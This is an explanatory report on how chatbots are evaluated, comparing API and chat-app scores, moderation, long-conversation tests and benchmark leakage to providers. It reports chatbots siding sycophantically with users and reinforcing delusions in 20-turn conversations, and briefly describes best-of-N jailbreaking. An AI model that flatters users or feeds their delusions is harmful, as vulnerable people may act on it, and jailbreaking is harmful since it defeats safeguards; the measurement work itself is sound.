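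The method also depends on having thousands of older models' answers to the same questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that metabench tended to do worse than its competitors when only 30 such models were available. The estimate may be less reliable for chat apps, because a chatbot with web search and a hidden system prompt may miss different questions than the models used to select the questions did.

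The organisers of a new shared task usually have no earlier answers. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) presents BestRand, a method whose advantage is greatest when records from only a few models are available, and uses five models in its main experiments. It notes that complete records are often costly to collect. If the organisers can't collect records from even five models, a plain random sample is the best choice because they can calculate its error.

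### Letting a program use the browser

Browser automation is a compromise between pasting by hand and using the API. In *GIScholarBench*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) automated a browser to test how chatbots handle academic literature on geographic information science. They collected 10,865 papers from 25 journals and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.3 to supply titles and identifiers, find related papers and suggest new research.

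A browser extension read the prompts from a file, entered them on the website one at a time, waited for each answer and saved it. It exported the results after every query so the team could resume an interrupted session. The team planned about 45,000 prompts per chatbot. At two minutes per prompt, doing this by hand would have taken one person about nine months of full-time work for each chatbot.

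The team chose the websites over the APIs because most people use the websites, where the provider may add search results, change the format or refuse a request. These features matter for the benchmark because a student looking for a reference will probably ask the chatbot rather than write a program.

But if the researchers used ordinary consumer accounts without special permission, they probably broke Anthropic's ban on scripts and, because the extension saved the answers, OpenAI's ban on automatic extraction. It is less clear whether they broke Google's terms. Wang and colleagues, who published their own browser tool, acknowledge that the terms may restrict this work "even for research purposes" and that others may face legal or practical barriers in repeating it. The organisers of a shared task could not reasonably ask thirty teams to take that risk.

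Lost answers can also distort the scores. Li and colleagues divided the number of correct titles or identifiers by 10,865 however many answers the extension had collected, so a missing answer counted as wrong. This stops a team from raising a score by dropping difficult items, but it also counts collection failures as the chatbot's mistakes. Claude's accuracy at finding a paper's title was 0.48 with one prompt and 0.28 with another that gave more context and asked Claude to check its answer. The longer prompt may have misled Claude, or the extension may have lost more answers. Readers cannot distinguish these explanations without knowing how many answers the extension collected for each prompt.

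Another team could rerun the same prompt file, but the websites will have changed. Li and colleagues warn that identical prompts may give different results in future runs.

| | By hand | Browser program | API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Tens to hundreds of items; 350 took four people several days | Thousands of items over days or weeks | Tens of thousands of items in hours |
| Cost | A subscription and a lot of staff time | A subscription, plus time to build and watch the program | A charge for every token, but little staff time |
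| Permission | Usually allowed if people don't share accounts | Anthropic forbids it without permission; OpenAI forbids saving answers automatically | Allowed within the provider's usage rules |
| Realism | High, though a fresh account lacks a normal user's history | The same as by hand | Lower, because the app's instructions and tools are missing |
| Repeatability | Poor, because the app changes and people make mistakes | Easy to rerun, but the app changes | Best, if the provider keeps a dated version available |

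A team with an important question about the app could run the full test through the API and check a few hundred randomly chosen items by hand in the app. That would reveal a large difference in scores between the two, but not one of two or three points.

### The election study that left chatbots out

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) studied what language models told people before the vote. They wrote 573 questions and worded each one 22 ways, for example by adding "I am a Democrat", for a total of 12,606 prompts. From July 23 to November 12, 2024, they put most of these prompts to 12 models nearly every day.

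The team did not use chatbots, although they recognised that most people meet language models that way. They say that chat apps had strict rate limits and that they saw no easy way to stop earlier chats from personalising later answers. Creating new accounts every day would have prevented the personalisation, but at a high cost. They do not mention the terms of service.

The number of prompts supports their decision. About 10,000 of the prompts had to be sent every day. Even at the pace Wang and colleagues used in 2026, one account can send only 1,200 a day, so each chatbot would have needed nine accounts running around the clock. Using new accounts every day would have required roughly a thousand per chatbot over the study.

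Using the APIs was expensive too. The team spent $33,482 on models and search services, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's models alone cost $13,779. To save money, the researchers cut off most models' answers after 128 tokens.

To imitate chatbots with internet access, the researchers connected three of the models to Google Search through outside software. This was a sensible substitute, but it used their own instructions and search tool rather than the provider's. The study can show how the models' answers changed during the campaign, but not what a voter saw in ChatGPT, and nobody can collect those answers now.

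### The health study that became a list of barriers

Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) could not use the API for *Testing the Black Box* because they wanted to study personalisation. They planned to test whether health chatbots give different answers to different kinds of people, and whether the chatbots tell users what they want to hear. They created simulated users who differed in location, browsing context, beliefs and social circumstances, and turned established questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into conversations.

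The researchers published an account of five barriers instead of scores. Single factual questions produced stable answers, and the chatbots' tendency to agree with the user appeared only over longer conversations. The apps did not disclose which signals affected their answers, and the researchers could not always reset a session to a clean state. Terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted large-scale testing. Scoring for accuracy missed tone and omissions, while a language model used as a grader might share the chatbot's bias. The chatbots also changed without a version number that would let another team repeat the work.

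Access is only part of the difficulty, because better questions and grading would still be hard to design even if every provider allowed scripts. The paper does not report how many accounts, prompts or blocked sessions were involved, so it is hard to judge how much each barrier contributed.

Gorijavolu and colleagues ask for a safe harbour that would let independent teams test at scale under browser-like conditions, with rate limits, privacy safeguards and audit logs. They also want chat apps to show a stable version identifier. This would be a much smaller concession for a provider and would help even a researcher who pastes in every question by hand.

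## Whether API scores hold for the chatbot

Chat apps are hard to test at scale, so most people who want to know how good a chatbot is rely on scores from the API. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The model scored X through the API.
2. The chatbot runs the same model.
3. Nothing else in the chatbot changes the answers much.
4. So the chatbot would score about X.

Wang and colleagues define context validity as the degree to which a result measured in one setting holds in another. A benchmark with good questions and accurate scoring can still lack context validity if the API and the app give different answers. When Wang and colleagues put the same questions to both, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and up to 28 points higher.

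### Whether the chatbot runs the same model

Outsiders have to rely on the company's statements about whether an API model matches its chatbot. OpenAI offers some API models so that people can evaluate what ChatGPT uses. Its documentation states that one of them, gpt-5-chat-latest, "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT" (quoted in Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). Kirgis and colleagues note that the two could still differ in fine-tuning, in the numerical precision of the weights, or in the safety filters around the model. ChatGPT may also pass a sensitive conversation to another model, and they found no sign that the API does this.

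Wang and colleagues matched each chatbot to the closest API name they could find. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, they used a dated version, which stays fixed even if OpenAI updates the app. For Gemini, they used one API model for two app options, with a low thinking level to represent "Fast" and a high one to represent "Thinking". These settings are a sensible guess, but only Google can confirm that they match the app.

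The chatbot therefore plausibly runs the same model, but this is unverified. It is easier to test whether the rest of the chatbot changes the answers, though any difference might still come from the model itself.

### Seven chatbots, nine benchmarks

Between March 6 and May 24, 2026, Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used the 858 metabench questions, which cover six benchmarks, and added three tests of behaviour that a provider might adjust in its app:

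- BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. They used 200 questions.
- AA-Omniscience asks for expert knowledge in fields such as law, health and finance. They used 200 questions here too.
- AITA takes its name from a Reddit forum, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask who was wrong. Each of the 100 pairs has one post whose author was in the right and a rewritten version whose author was in the wrong. A model that sides with the author both times counts as sycophantic.

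The researchers asked every question five times on each interface. Their program opened a chat, selected the model and prepared the prompt, then waited until all other sessions, including those using the API, were ready. It sent the prompts within seconds of one another, so an update was unlikely to fall between them. The researchers turned off memory and other personal settings, and disabled tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini had no switch for tools, so they began each prompt there by asking the model not to search the web.

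The same software scored both sets of answers after removing the app's formatting. One of the researchers then checked 1,280 answers, mostly ones that the software had marked wrong or couldn't read, and agreed with the software's scores on 98.7% of them. Scoring errors therefore probably don't explain the results.

| Chatbot | API lead in accuracy | Agreement between runs, API | Agreement between runs, app |
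| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 points | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 points | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 points | 97.1% | 96.1% |

The API led by an average of 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. It scored higher in 52 of the 63 pairings of chatbot and benchmark, and the app scored higher in seven. The difference was significant in 42 pairings after correction for the number of comparisons. Two of those 42 favoured the app, both with GPT 5.3 Instant.

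Agreement between runs, the chance that two attempts at the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the apps. Most of this difference comes from ChatGPT. The other five chatbots were only about one percentage point less consistent in the app.

AITA has a large effect on the average accuracy gap. Without it, the mean gap across the other eight benchmarks is about 2.3 points. The largest single gap was Claude Haiku's on AITA, where it sided with both authors in about 27% of pairs through the API and 56% in the app. Gemini 3 Flash Fast had a 19-point gap on the same test. A gap on AITA matters more than a few lost points on a science test, because someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel may act on the answer.

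GPT 5.4 Thinking also had a 19-point gap, on WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things a sentence refers to. It scored 94% through the API and 75% in the app. The gap varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The researchers collected the data on March 8, three days after the date in the API model's name. A temporary fault in a newly launched product could have caused the gap, but nobody can check that now.

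Wang and colleagues compare GPT 5.4 Thinking's average gap of 4.6 points between app and API with the difference between two model versions. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off differed by an average of 4.5 points, with a standard error of 1.57, so the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. The 4.5-point average ignores which model did better. The newer model scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks, and 1.3 points lower overall. The gap between app and API is therefore about as large as the difference between two similar models, but this doesn't mean that using the app is like going back to an earlier version.

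### How the rankings changed

The gaps between API and app scores weren't equal, so the ranking of chatbots could differ between the two. If every app had scored three points lower, the order would have stayed the same, and a reader who only wants to know which chatbot is best might not have minded.

Wang and colleagues compared the two orders of the seven systems with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the nine benchmarks.

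On AA-Omniscience, the rank correlation was 0.96. Only second and third place changed, with Gemini 3 Flash Fast falling to third and GPT 5.4 Thinking rising to second, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/336. Scores ranged from 12% to 63%, so most systems were too far apart for a difference of a few points to change their order.

On MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, the correlation between the API and app rankings was only 0.11. GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from second to sixth in the app, and Gemini 3 Flash Fast rose from sixth to second. Those two moves account for nearly two-thirds of the sum of squared rank differences. But the API scores ranged only from 93.0% to 96.4%, and the shortened test has 96 questions, so the best and worst systems were only about three questions apart.

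With scores that close, the ranking could change between two rounds of API tests. The researchers don't report how well two sets of API runs agree on the order, so it is unclear how much of the change in ranking comes from the apps. The average of 0.52 is a good reason to distrust small differences on a leaderboard, but it is weak evidence that the true order is different in the apps.

The ranking of the two GPT models on BBQ reversed between the API and the app. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Someone who used the API scores to choose the ChatGPT model less prone to stereotypes would have picked the one that did worse in ChatGPT.

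Even this reversal is uncertain. In a separate check, the researchers ran the same 200 questions through GPT 5.3 Instant on three accounts of the same type and got scores of 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The differences between accounts were not statistically significant, but if the main test had produced the 90.7% score, GPT 5.3 Instant would have had no lead in the app.

### Trying to reproduce the chatbot through the API

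If testers could copy the chatbot's settings into an API request, they could avoid the app and its restrictions. The table shows the layers between the user and the model, and how Wang and colleagues dealt with each.

| Layer | What may differ in the app | How the researchers dealt with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text and formatting | Added citations, headings and buttons | Sent the same plain text and removed formatting from the answers |
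| Account and routing | Subscription plan, experimental group | Used one plan per provider and compared accounts on BBQ |
| Personal context | Memory, earlier chats, custom instructions | Switched these off and opened new chats |
| Hidden instructions | The provider's system prompt | Added publicly circulated copies to API requests |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, amount of reasoning | Varied these through the API on two benchmarks |
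| Tools | Web search, running code | Switched them off, or asked Gemini not to search |
| Servers | Batching, caching | Could not observe these |
| Model | A different checkpoint | Could not observe this |

The researchers had system prompts for five of the seven chatbots. Adding them to the API lowered agreement between runs from 97.2% to 95.4%. Agreement in the apps was 94.8%, and the remaining difference was not significant.

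The system prompts barely changed the average accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues report that its size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The average of the 45 gaps in their results table is lower, about 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, so they probably calculated theirs question by question.

That average includes some large changes. With its system prompt added, GPT 5.4 Thinking's AITA score dropped from 84.8% to 73.4%, close to the app's 75.6%. But Claude Opus's score on the same test rose from 79.2% to 88.0%, further from its app's 68.1%. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, GPT 5.3 Instant's score fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, while its app scored 91.3%.

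System prompts affect scores, and the circulated copies may be incomplete or out of date, so the real prompts could still explain much of the gap. The experiment shows only that outsiders couldn't reproduce the apps' accuracy with the copies they had.

The researchers also varied temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. None of the eight comparisons showed a significant change in accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight cases, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

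These tests were small, with three runs per setting, and they didn't include WinoGrande or AITA, where the gaps were largest. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API with reasoning off, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0%. An app that cut reasoning short on easy-looking questions could therefore lose up to nine points, which is less than the 19-point gap. The HellaSwag results are evidence against shortened reasoning as a general explanation, because turning reasoning off lowered the score by 13 points there, while the app scored less than one point below the API.

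In the main test, Claude Sonnet scored 93.1% on BBQ in the app, but in the check that compared accounts, it scored about 84% on each of three accounts. This nine-point difference raises a question about the main results, because it is six times Sonnet's gap between API and app on that benchmark. The researchers don't explain it. Either the app changed or the two tests differed in some way the researchers don't describe.

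The study also used only one subscription plan per provider, and for ChatGPT it was Enterprise, which most people don't have. It is still the best available evidence on the size of the gap, because it synchronised prompts, repeated runs and covered a range of systems. Its average is more reliable than the result for any single pairing, but the results can't show which layer is responsible for the gap.

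### A second test of ChatGPT

In a smaller study, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT 5.3 Instant on 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. They asked each question three times through the API and three times in the app without logging in, with web search off and again with it on.

| Test | API, no search | App, no search | API, search | App, search |
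| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the app scored lower on both tests, which fits the general pattern. But Wang and colleagues had found the app 2.5 points ahead on BBQ for the same model. The two teams drew different questions from BBQ and used different kinds of access, and the BBQ gap in the second study was only borderline significant. A tester therefore can't assume that a gap found on one plan and one sample will have the same size, or even the same direction, on another.

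Search lowered accuracy in both the API and the chat app, and reversed the SafetyBench result. This makes it hard to correct API scores by a single factor, because a chat app may turn search on or off automatically.

Encarnación and colleagues also measured how often answers to the same question differ by chance. On BBQ without search, two API answers disagreed 8.9% of the time and two app answers disagreed 10.0% of the time. An API answer and an app answer disagreed 13.0% of the time. Switching between the API and the app therefore has an effect, but most of the disagreement between a single API answer and a single app answer would occur even without the switch.

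### Moderation

Providers have good reasons to moderate a public app more strictly than an API. For example, AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation*, a 2024 report, found that Google had put safeguards for election questions into the web version of Gemini but not into the API, so a test through the API would have missed them.

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) looked for a more general pattern. In one week of October 2025, they put 100 sensitive statements and questions about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other topics to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, through both the API and the web interface. They scripted the API prompts but had to enter the web prompts by hand after the sites blocked their automation. Two of the researchers together judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or filtered. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5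 judged the same pairs separately.

| Judge | Gemini: web stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The numbers are pairs out of 100, and the remaining pairs were ties. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently stricter, since every judge found them stricter in more pairs than the API versions. But the researchers' own counts of 6 against 4 and 3 against 1, and GPT-4o's counts, could easily be due to chance. Only Claude Haiku found a large difference, and it agreed with the researchers on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

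The team also used a classifier, a smaller model trained to label individual answers as moderated or not. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated. For Gemini, the rate was higher through the API, at 89% compared with 78% on the web.

Length may have affected some of these judgments. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's API answers were about a third longer than its web answers. The researchers also put their introductory sentence in the system prompt for the API but in the message itself on the web. They had only one answer from each surface, so they couldn't tell how often two answers from the same surface would have differed.

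The study therefore shows that the two surfaces gave noticeably different answers, but it is weak evidence that the web is stricter in general. The Gemini election safeguards are a better reason to test moderation in the app, because that difference came from a specific rule that applied to only one surface.

### Long conversations

Benchmarks mostly test models on one question at a time, but some of the worst reported harms from chatbots came from long conversations in which the chatbot encouraged a user's delusions. Kirgis and colleagues tested such conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, signs of mania and similar subjects, and had another model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user for 20 turns. They ran each opening message with both models, through both the API and the ChatGPT website, for 56 conversations in total. Research assistants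 pasted each message into the website by hand.

Two assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and surface | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
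| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website, though with 14 conversations per row that difference could be chance. Testing through the API therefore overstated the improvement from one model to the next. Harmful behaviour fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but by a factor of 3.3 on the website, where people use ChatGPT.

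The two assistants agreed only moderately on individual replies, but the main results hold with either one's grades and with GPT-5's. The difference between ChatGPT-4o's two surfaces was largest early in the conversations and disappeared after about turn 15. A five-turn test would therefore have shown a bigger gap than a twenty-turn one.

The API results for ChatGPT-5 had also changed since the summer. Kirgis and colleagues adapted an existing benchmark, whose creators had run the same 14 openings under the same API name in August 2025. Harmful behaviour was then about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By early October, helpful behaviour was more common by a similar factor. An API score may therefore be out of date within two months even for the API itself, apart from whether it applies to the app.

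### Which questions need the chat interface

API scores are relevant to a company that builds a product on the provider's API, although the company's system prompt and tools will change the results. They also suit a shared task that compares methods, provided every team uses the same model and settings. They can support rough conclusions about chatbots when the models' scores differ widely. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Haiku scored 14% through the API and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking scored 63%, and the gap between their apps' scores was about the same size.

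An API score can't show which of two closely matched chatbots is better. It is also a poor guide to how a chatbot flatters people, what its safeguards block, or how it handles a long, troubling conversation, because the provider may influence all of these through parts of the chatbot other than the model.

The sources a chatbot cites also need testing in the app. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each. As soon as the app answered, they sent the same question to the API with search available. On average, only 12.0% of the websites cited by the ChatGPT app or API appeared in both answers, compared with 14.8% for Gemini. Between the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, the overlap was 5.4%.

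Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, which brings it under the Digital Services Act's rules on audits and researchers' access to data. An auditor who checked ChatGPT's shopping advice only through the API would mostly examine sources that consumers never see.

Personalisation is even harder to account for, because a plain API request contains none of the user's history. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, asked 15 volunteers to fill in 11 psychological questionnaires and then have the chatbots they regularly used do the same. They report correlations between users' answers and their chatbots' answers. The study can't establish that memory was the cause, because the sample was small and the volunteers used different models.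 A better study would still need real accounts or realistic imitations of them.

The contract terms hinder tests for small gaps more than tests for large ones. A gap as large as Claude Haiku's on AITA would show up clearly in 100 pairs of posts, which one person could paste in by hand in about seven hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.4-point gap at around 90% accuracy, a team would need roughly 1,200 questions on each surface, or fewer if it used the same questions on both. Few teams would do that by hand, and automating the work with a browser program would often break the terms.

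## Keeping test questions secret from the provider

Anyone who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the provider. If the provider later trains on them, a private test set becomes little better than a public one, and its owners may never find out.

A model can benefit from training on test questions even if nobody sends the answers. Researchers usually send each question with instructions for the task, and some add worked examples. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which training on such text without any correct answers improved a model's performance.

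### What happens to a stored prompt

Storage alone does not spoil a benchmark. The risk depends on what the provider does with the stored prompts:

- Software may scan them for signs of misuse, such as attempts to plan a cyberattack. Scanning teaches the model nothing, but a copy of the questions now sits on a server, where an attacker could steal it or a court could demand it.
- Staff may read some of them, typically after the software has flagged something. The secret then depends on a few more people.
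- The company may add them to its training data. This is the use that directly damages the benchmark.

Consumer chats and API traffic come under different terms. In 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but not on text sent through the API. Anyone who tests through a consumer app should check its settings, as Epoch AI's evaluators did before they entered the FrontierMath problems into Gemini.

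Opting out of training does not necessarily stop a provider from storing prompts. Anthropic stores prompts and answers from all its consumer plans and from Claude chat on its Enterprise plan, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Zero data retention, a provider's agreement not to store a customer's prompts and outputs, is mainly for organisations that connect their own software to a model. Having an API key isn't enough to get it from OpenAI, which offers it only to businesses it has approved, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

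The same article gives an example of why a promise not to train on data is weaker than a promise not to keep it. In 2025, a court in *The New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

### Benchmarks pasted into ChatGPT

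Balloccu and colleagues tried to measure how many test questions researchers had given OpenAI in ChatGPT's first year. They searched for papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 255, kept the 212 that were relevant, and worked out how each team had accessed the model. Based on OpenAI's policy, they counted questions as leaked if they were sent through the website but not if they were sent through the API.

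Ninety papers, about 42%, used the ChatGPT website and together exposed about 4.7 million items from 263 benchmarks. Most of these papers date from before OpenAI released the ChatGPT API in March 2023, but some teams kept using the website until September, often because it was free.

The figure of 4.7 million is rough. If a paper didn't mention taking a sample, the reviewers assumed that it had used the whole dataset. About 94% of the items come from datasets that the reviewers treated as a single block, without separate training and test portions. Only 5.6%, or about 260,000 items, come from portions they could identify as test or development data. Whole datasets could have been submitted without pasting them in by hand, since many of the papers mentioned unofficial programs that sent prompts to the website automatically. The count may also be too low, because the reviewers counted only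 the largest amount when several papers had used the same dataset, and they couldn't see the questions that teams had tried out while writing their prompts.

The reviewers could not establish whether OpenAI trained on any of this material. They found no sign that any team had opted out, but that shows only that OpenAI's policy allowed training. Many of the benchmarks were already on the public web, so a model could have learned them there. Balloccu and colleagues point to earlier work in which ChatGPT, after updates, did better on benchmarks it had previously seen. That is weak evidence, because an updated model may do better on unfamiliar tests too.

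Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was trained on a benchmark by asking it to recite the benchmark. This test detects only the most extreme memorisation, and some providers block output that closely matches the training data.

Pasting questions into a chat app by hand can therefore expose a benchmark more than using the API does, although it is the safest way to respect a ban on scripts. The app may also search the web while it answers, and the search terms may contain part of the question. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps web search off in its own tests partly for this reason. A team that can test a model only through its app should turn off training and search where the app allows it, and should assume that the questions are no longer fully private.

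### ARC Prize's tiers and warning signs

The foundation relies on zero data retention to protect its semi-private set, which it sends to hosted models. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year, so recent scores depend on tasks that providers have had less time to see. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks in its semi-private set and 120 in its private set, which is used for competition entries. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the private set as "theoretically free from leakage".

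The foundation checks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Anyone can train on the public tasks, so a model may do better on them than on unseen tasks of similar difficulty. If the gap between the two scores shrinks from one generation of models to the next, the semi-private tasks may have leaked.

The gap also shrinks when a benchmark becomes too easy. In November 2026, ten entries in ARC Prize's *Results* had scores of exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

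Differences in difficulty also make it hard to interpret gaps between public and semi-private scores. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games with unstated rules, the foundation expects higher scores on the semi-private set because it considers the public games harder. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private one, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The model may have overfitted to the public games, or those games may not be harder for it.

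An open-weight model tested only on the foundation's own machines would make a useful control. Testing it could not have leaked the semi-private tasks, so the gap between its public and semi-private scores would give some idea of what to expect without a leak. The model could still have been trained on the public tasks, so several such models would be better than one.

The foundation also uses the gap to check systems submitted by outside teams. It allows a difference of up to 3 percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, 10 on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 15-point limit can't flag a system that scores below 15% on both sets. The 3-point limit may flag too many systems that have no unfair advantage on either set. If the two sets of 120 tasks were independent random samples, such a system with a 90% success rate would get scores more than 3 points apart over 40% of the time. The foundation has matched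 the difficulty of the two sets, which should reduce that figure, but chance probably still affects which systems pass.

Keeping the tasks secret also doesn't stop a company from training on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. Ning thought the results were consistent with training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that they didn't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. The Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained on, but they are a good reason to check a new score against a less famous test.

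### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, it began requiring that all prompts and answers for both models be stored for 30 days. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but organisations with zero data retention had to give that up to use the new models.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. Each may look harmless alone. Espionage and data extortion campaigns can also be hard to recognise from a single prompt. Anthropic said that automated systems would review the stored data, that only a small group of approved staff could read it, and that a log would record every access. It would delete the data after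 30 days unless its systems had flagged something or the law required it to keep a copy. Under its general policy, it could keep flagged content for up to two years.

The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The rule that prevented this also covered Fable 5 on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms, so using a cloud company would not have helped.

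Other evaluators ran their tests anyway. Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, most of which is also unpublished, and measured 87% accuracy on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI may have judged the risk differently or had its own arrangement with Anthropic.

The extra risk to the puzzles was probably small, because Anthropic was storing the prompts to look for misuse and a safety reviewer would have little reason to read abstract puzzles. But the foundation asks every provider for the same promise, and an exception for Anthropic would have made it harder to insist on it with OpenAI or Google. The foundation also couldn't have reversed a leak. Refusing was reasonable, though it left the leaderboard without a verified score for one of the strongest public models.

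Fable 5 was then unavailable for almost three weeks under the US export directive. The storage rule still applied when it returned on July 1, as Lutkus (2026) noted in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

The rule did not apply to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic applies it only to what it calls covered models, and its *Covered Models* lists versions of Fable and Mythos but not Opus. Customers with zero data retention could therefore keep that arrangement when they used Opus 5. On July 24, the day Anthropic released the model, the foundation published semi-private scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation tested ARC-AGI-3 at only one reasoning level because it had little time.

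Anthropic softened its rule around the time it released Fable 5.1, at the end of August. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will let customers hold the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can ask for zero data retention on the Fable models "for their own internal business applications". Anthropic can withdraw this option, and it is unclear whether an outside benchmark counts as an internal business application.

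ARC Prize eventually scored Fable 5, and by November 2026 listed it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. The entry gives the model's release date, June 9, but not the date or terms of the test. ARC Prize's policy still requires zero data retention from every provider, so the foundation most likely used Anthropic's temporary option or a private agreement. Fable 5.2, another covered model, has scores on all three benchmarks.

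The Decoder's July article, citing ARC Prize, says Anthropic's "Fable-class" models scored around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's list has no such score for Fable 5, so the figure may come from the public games, which don't need protection.

### What each remedy asks of the provider

| Remedy | What the provider has to do | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero data retention for evaluators | Stop storing one customer's prompts | The evaluator can't check that nothing remains, and the provider can end the arrangement |
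| Storage under the evaluator's control | Build monitoring software that works on data held elsewhere | The provider's software still reads the questions |
| Fresh questions each round | Nothing | New questions cost money, and scores from different rounds are hard to compare |
| Offline test of an open-weight model | Release the weights | The benchmark leaves out hosted models |
| Offline test of a hosted model | Let the model run on machines outside its control | The provider risks losing its weights |

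The quickest remedy is for providers to waive data retention for evaluators. A run of a few hundred puzzles is a tiny part of a provider's traffic, and Anthropic's real-time safety filters stay on even when the company stores nothing. The risk is greater when the benchmark tests hacking, because the prompts look like the attacks the provider wants to detect. The provider would need to know who the evaluator is, and it could again favour testers it likes.

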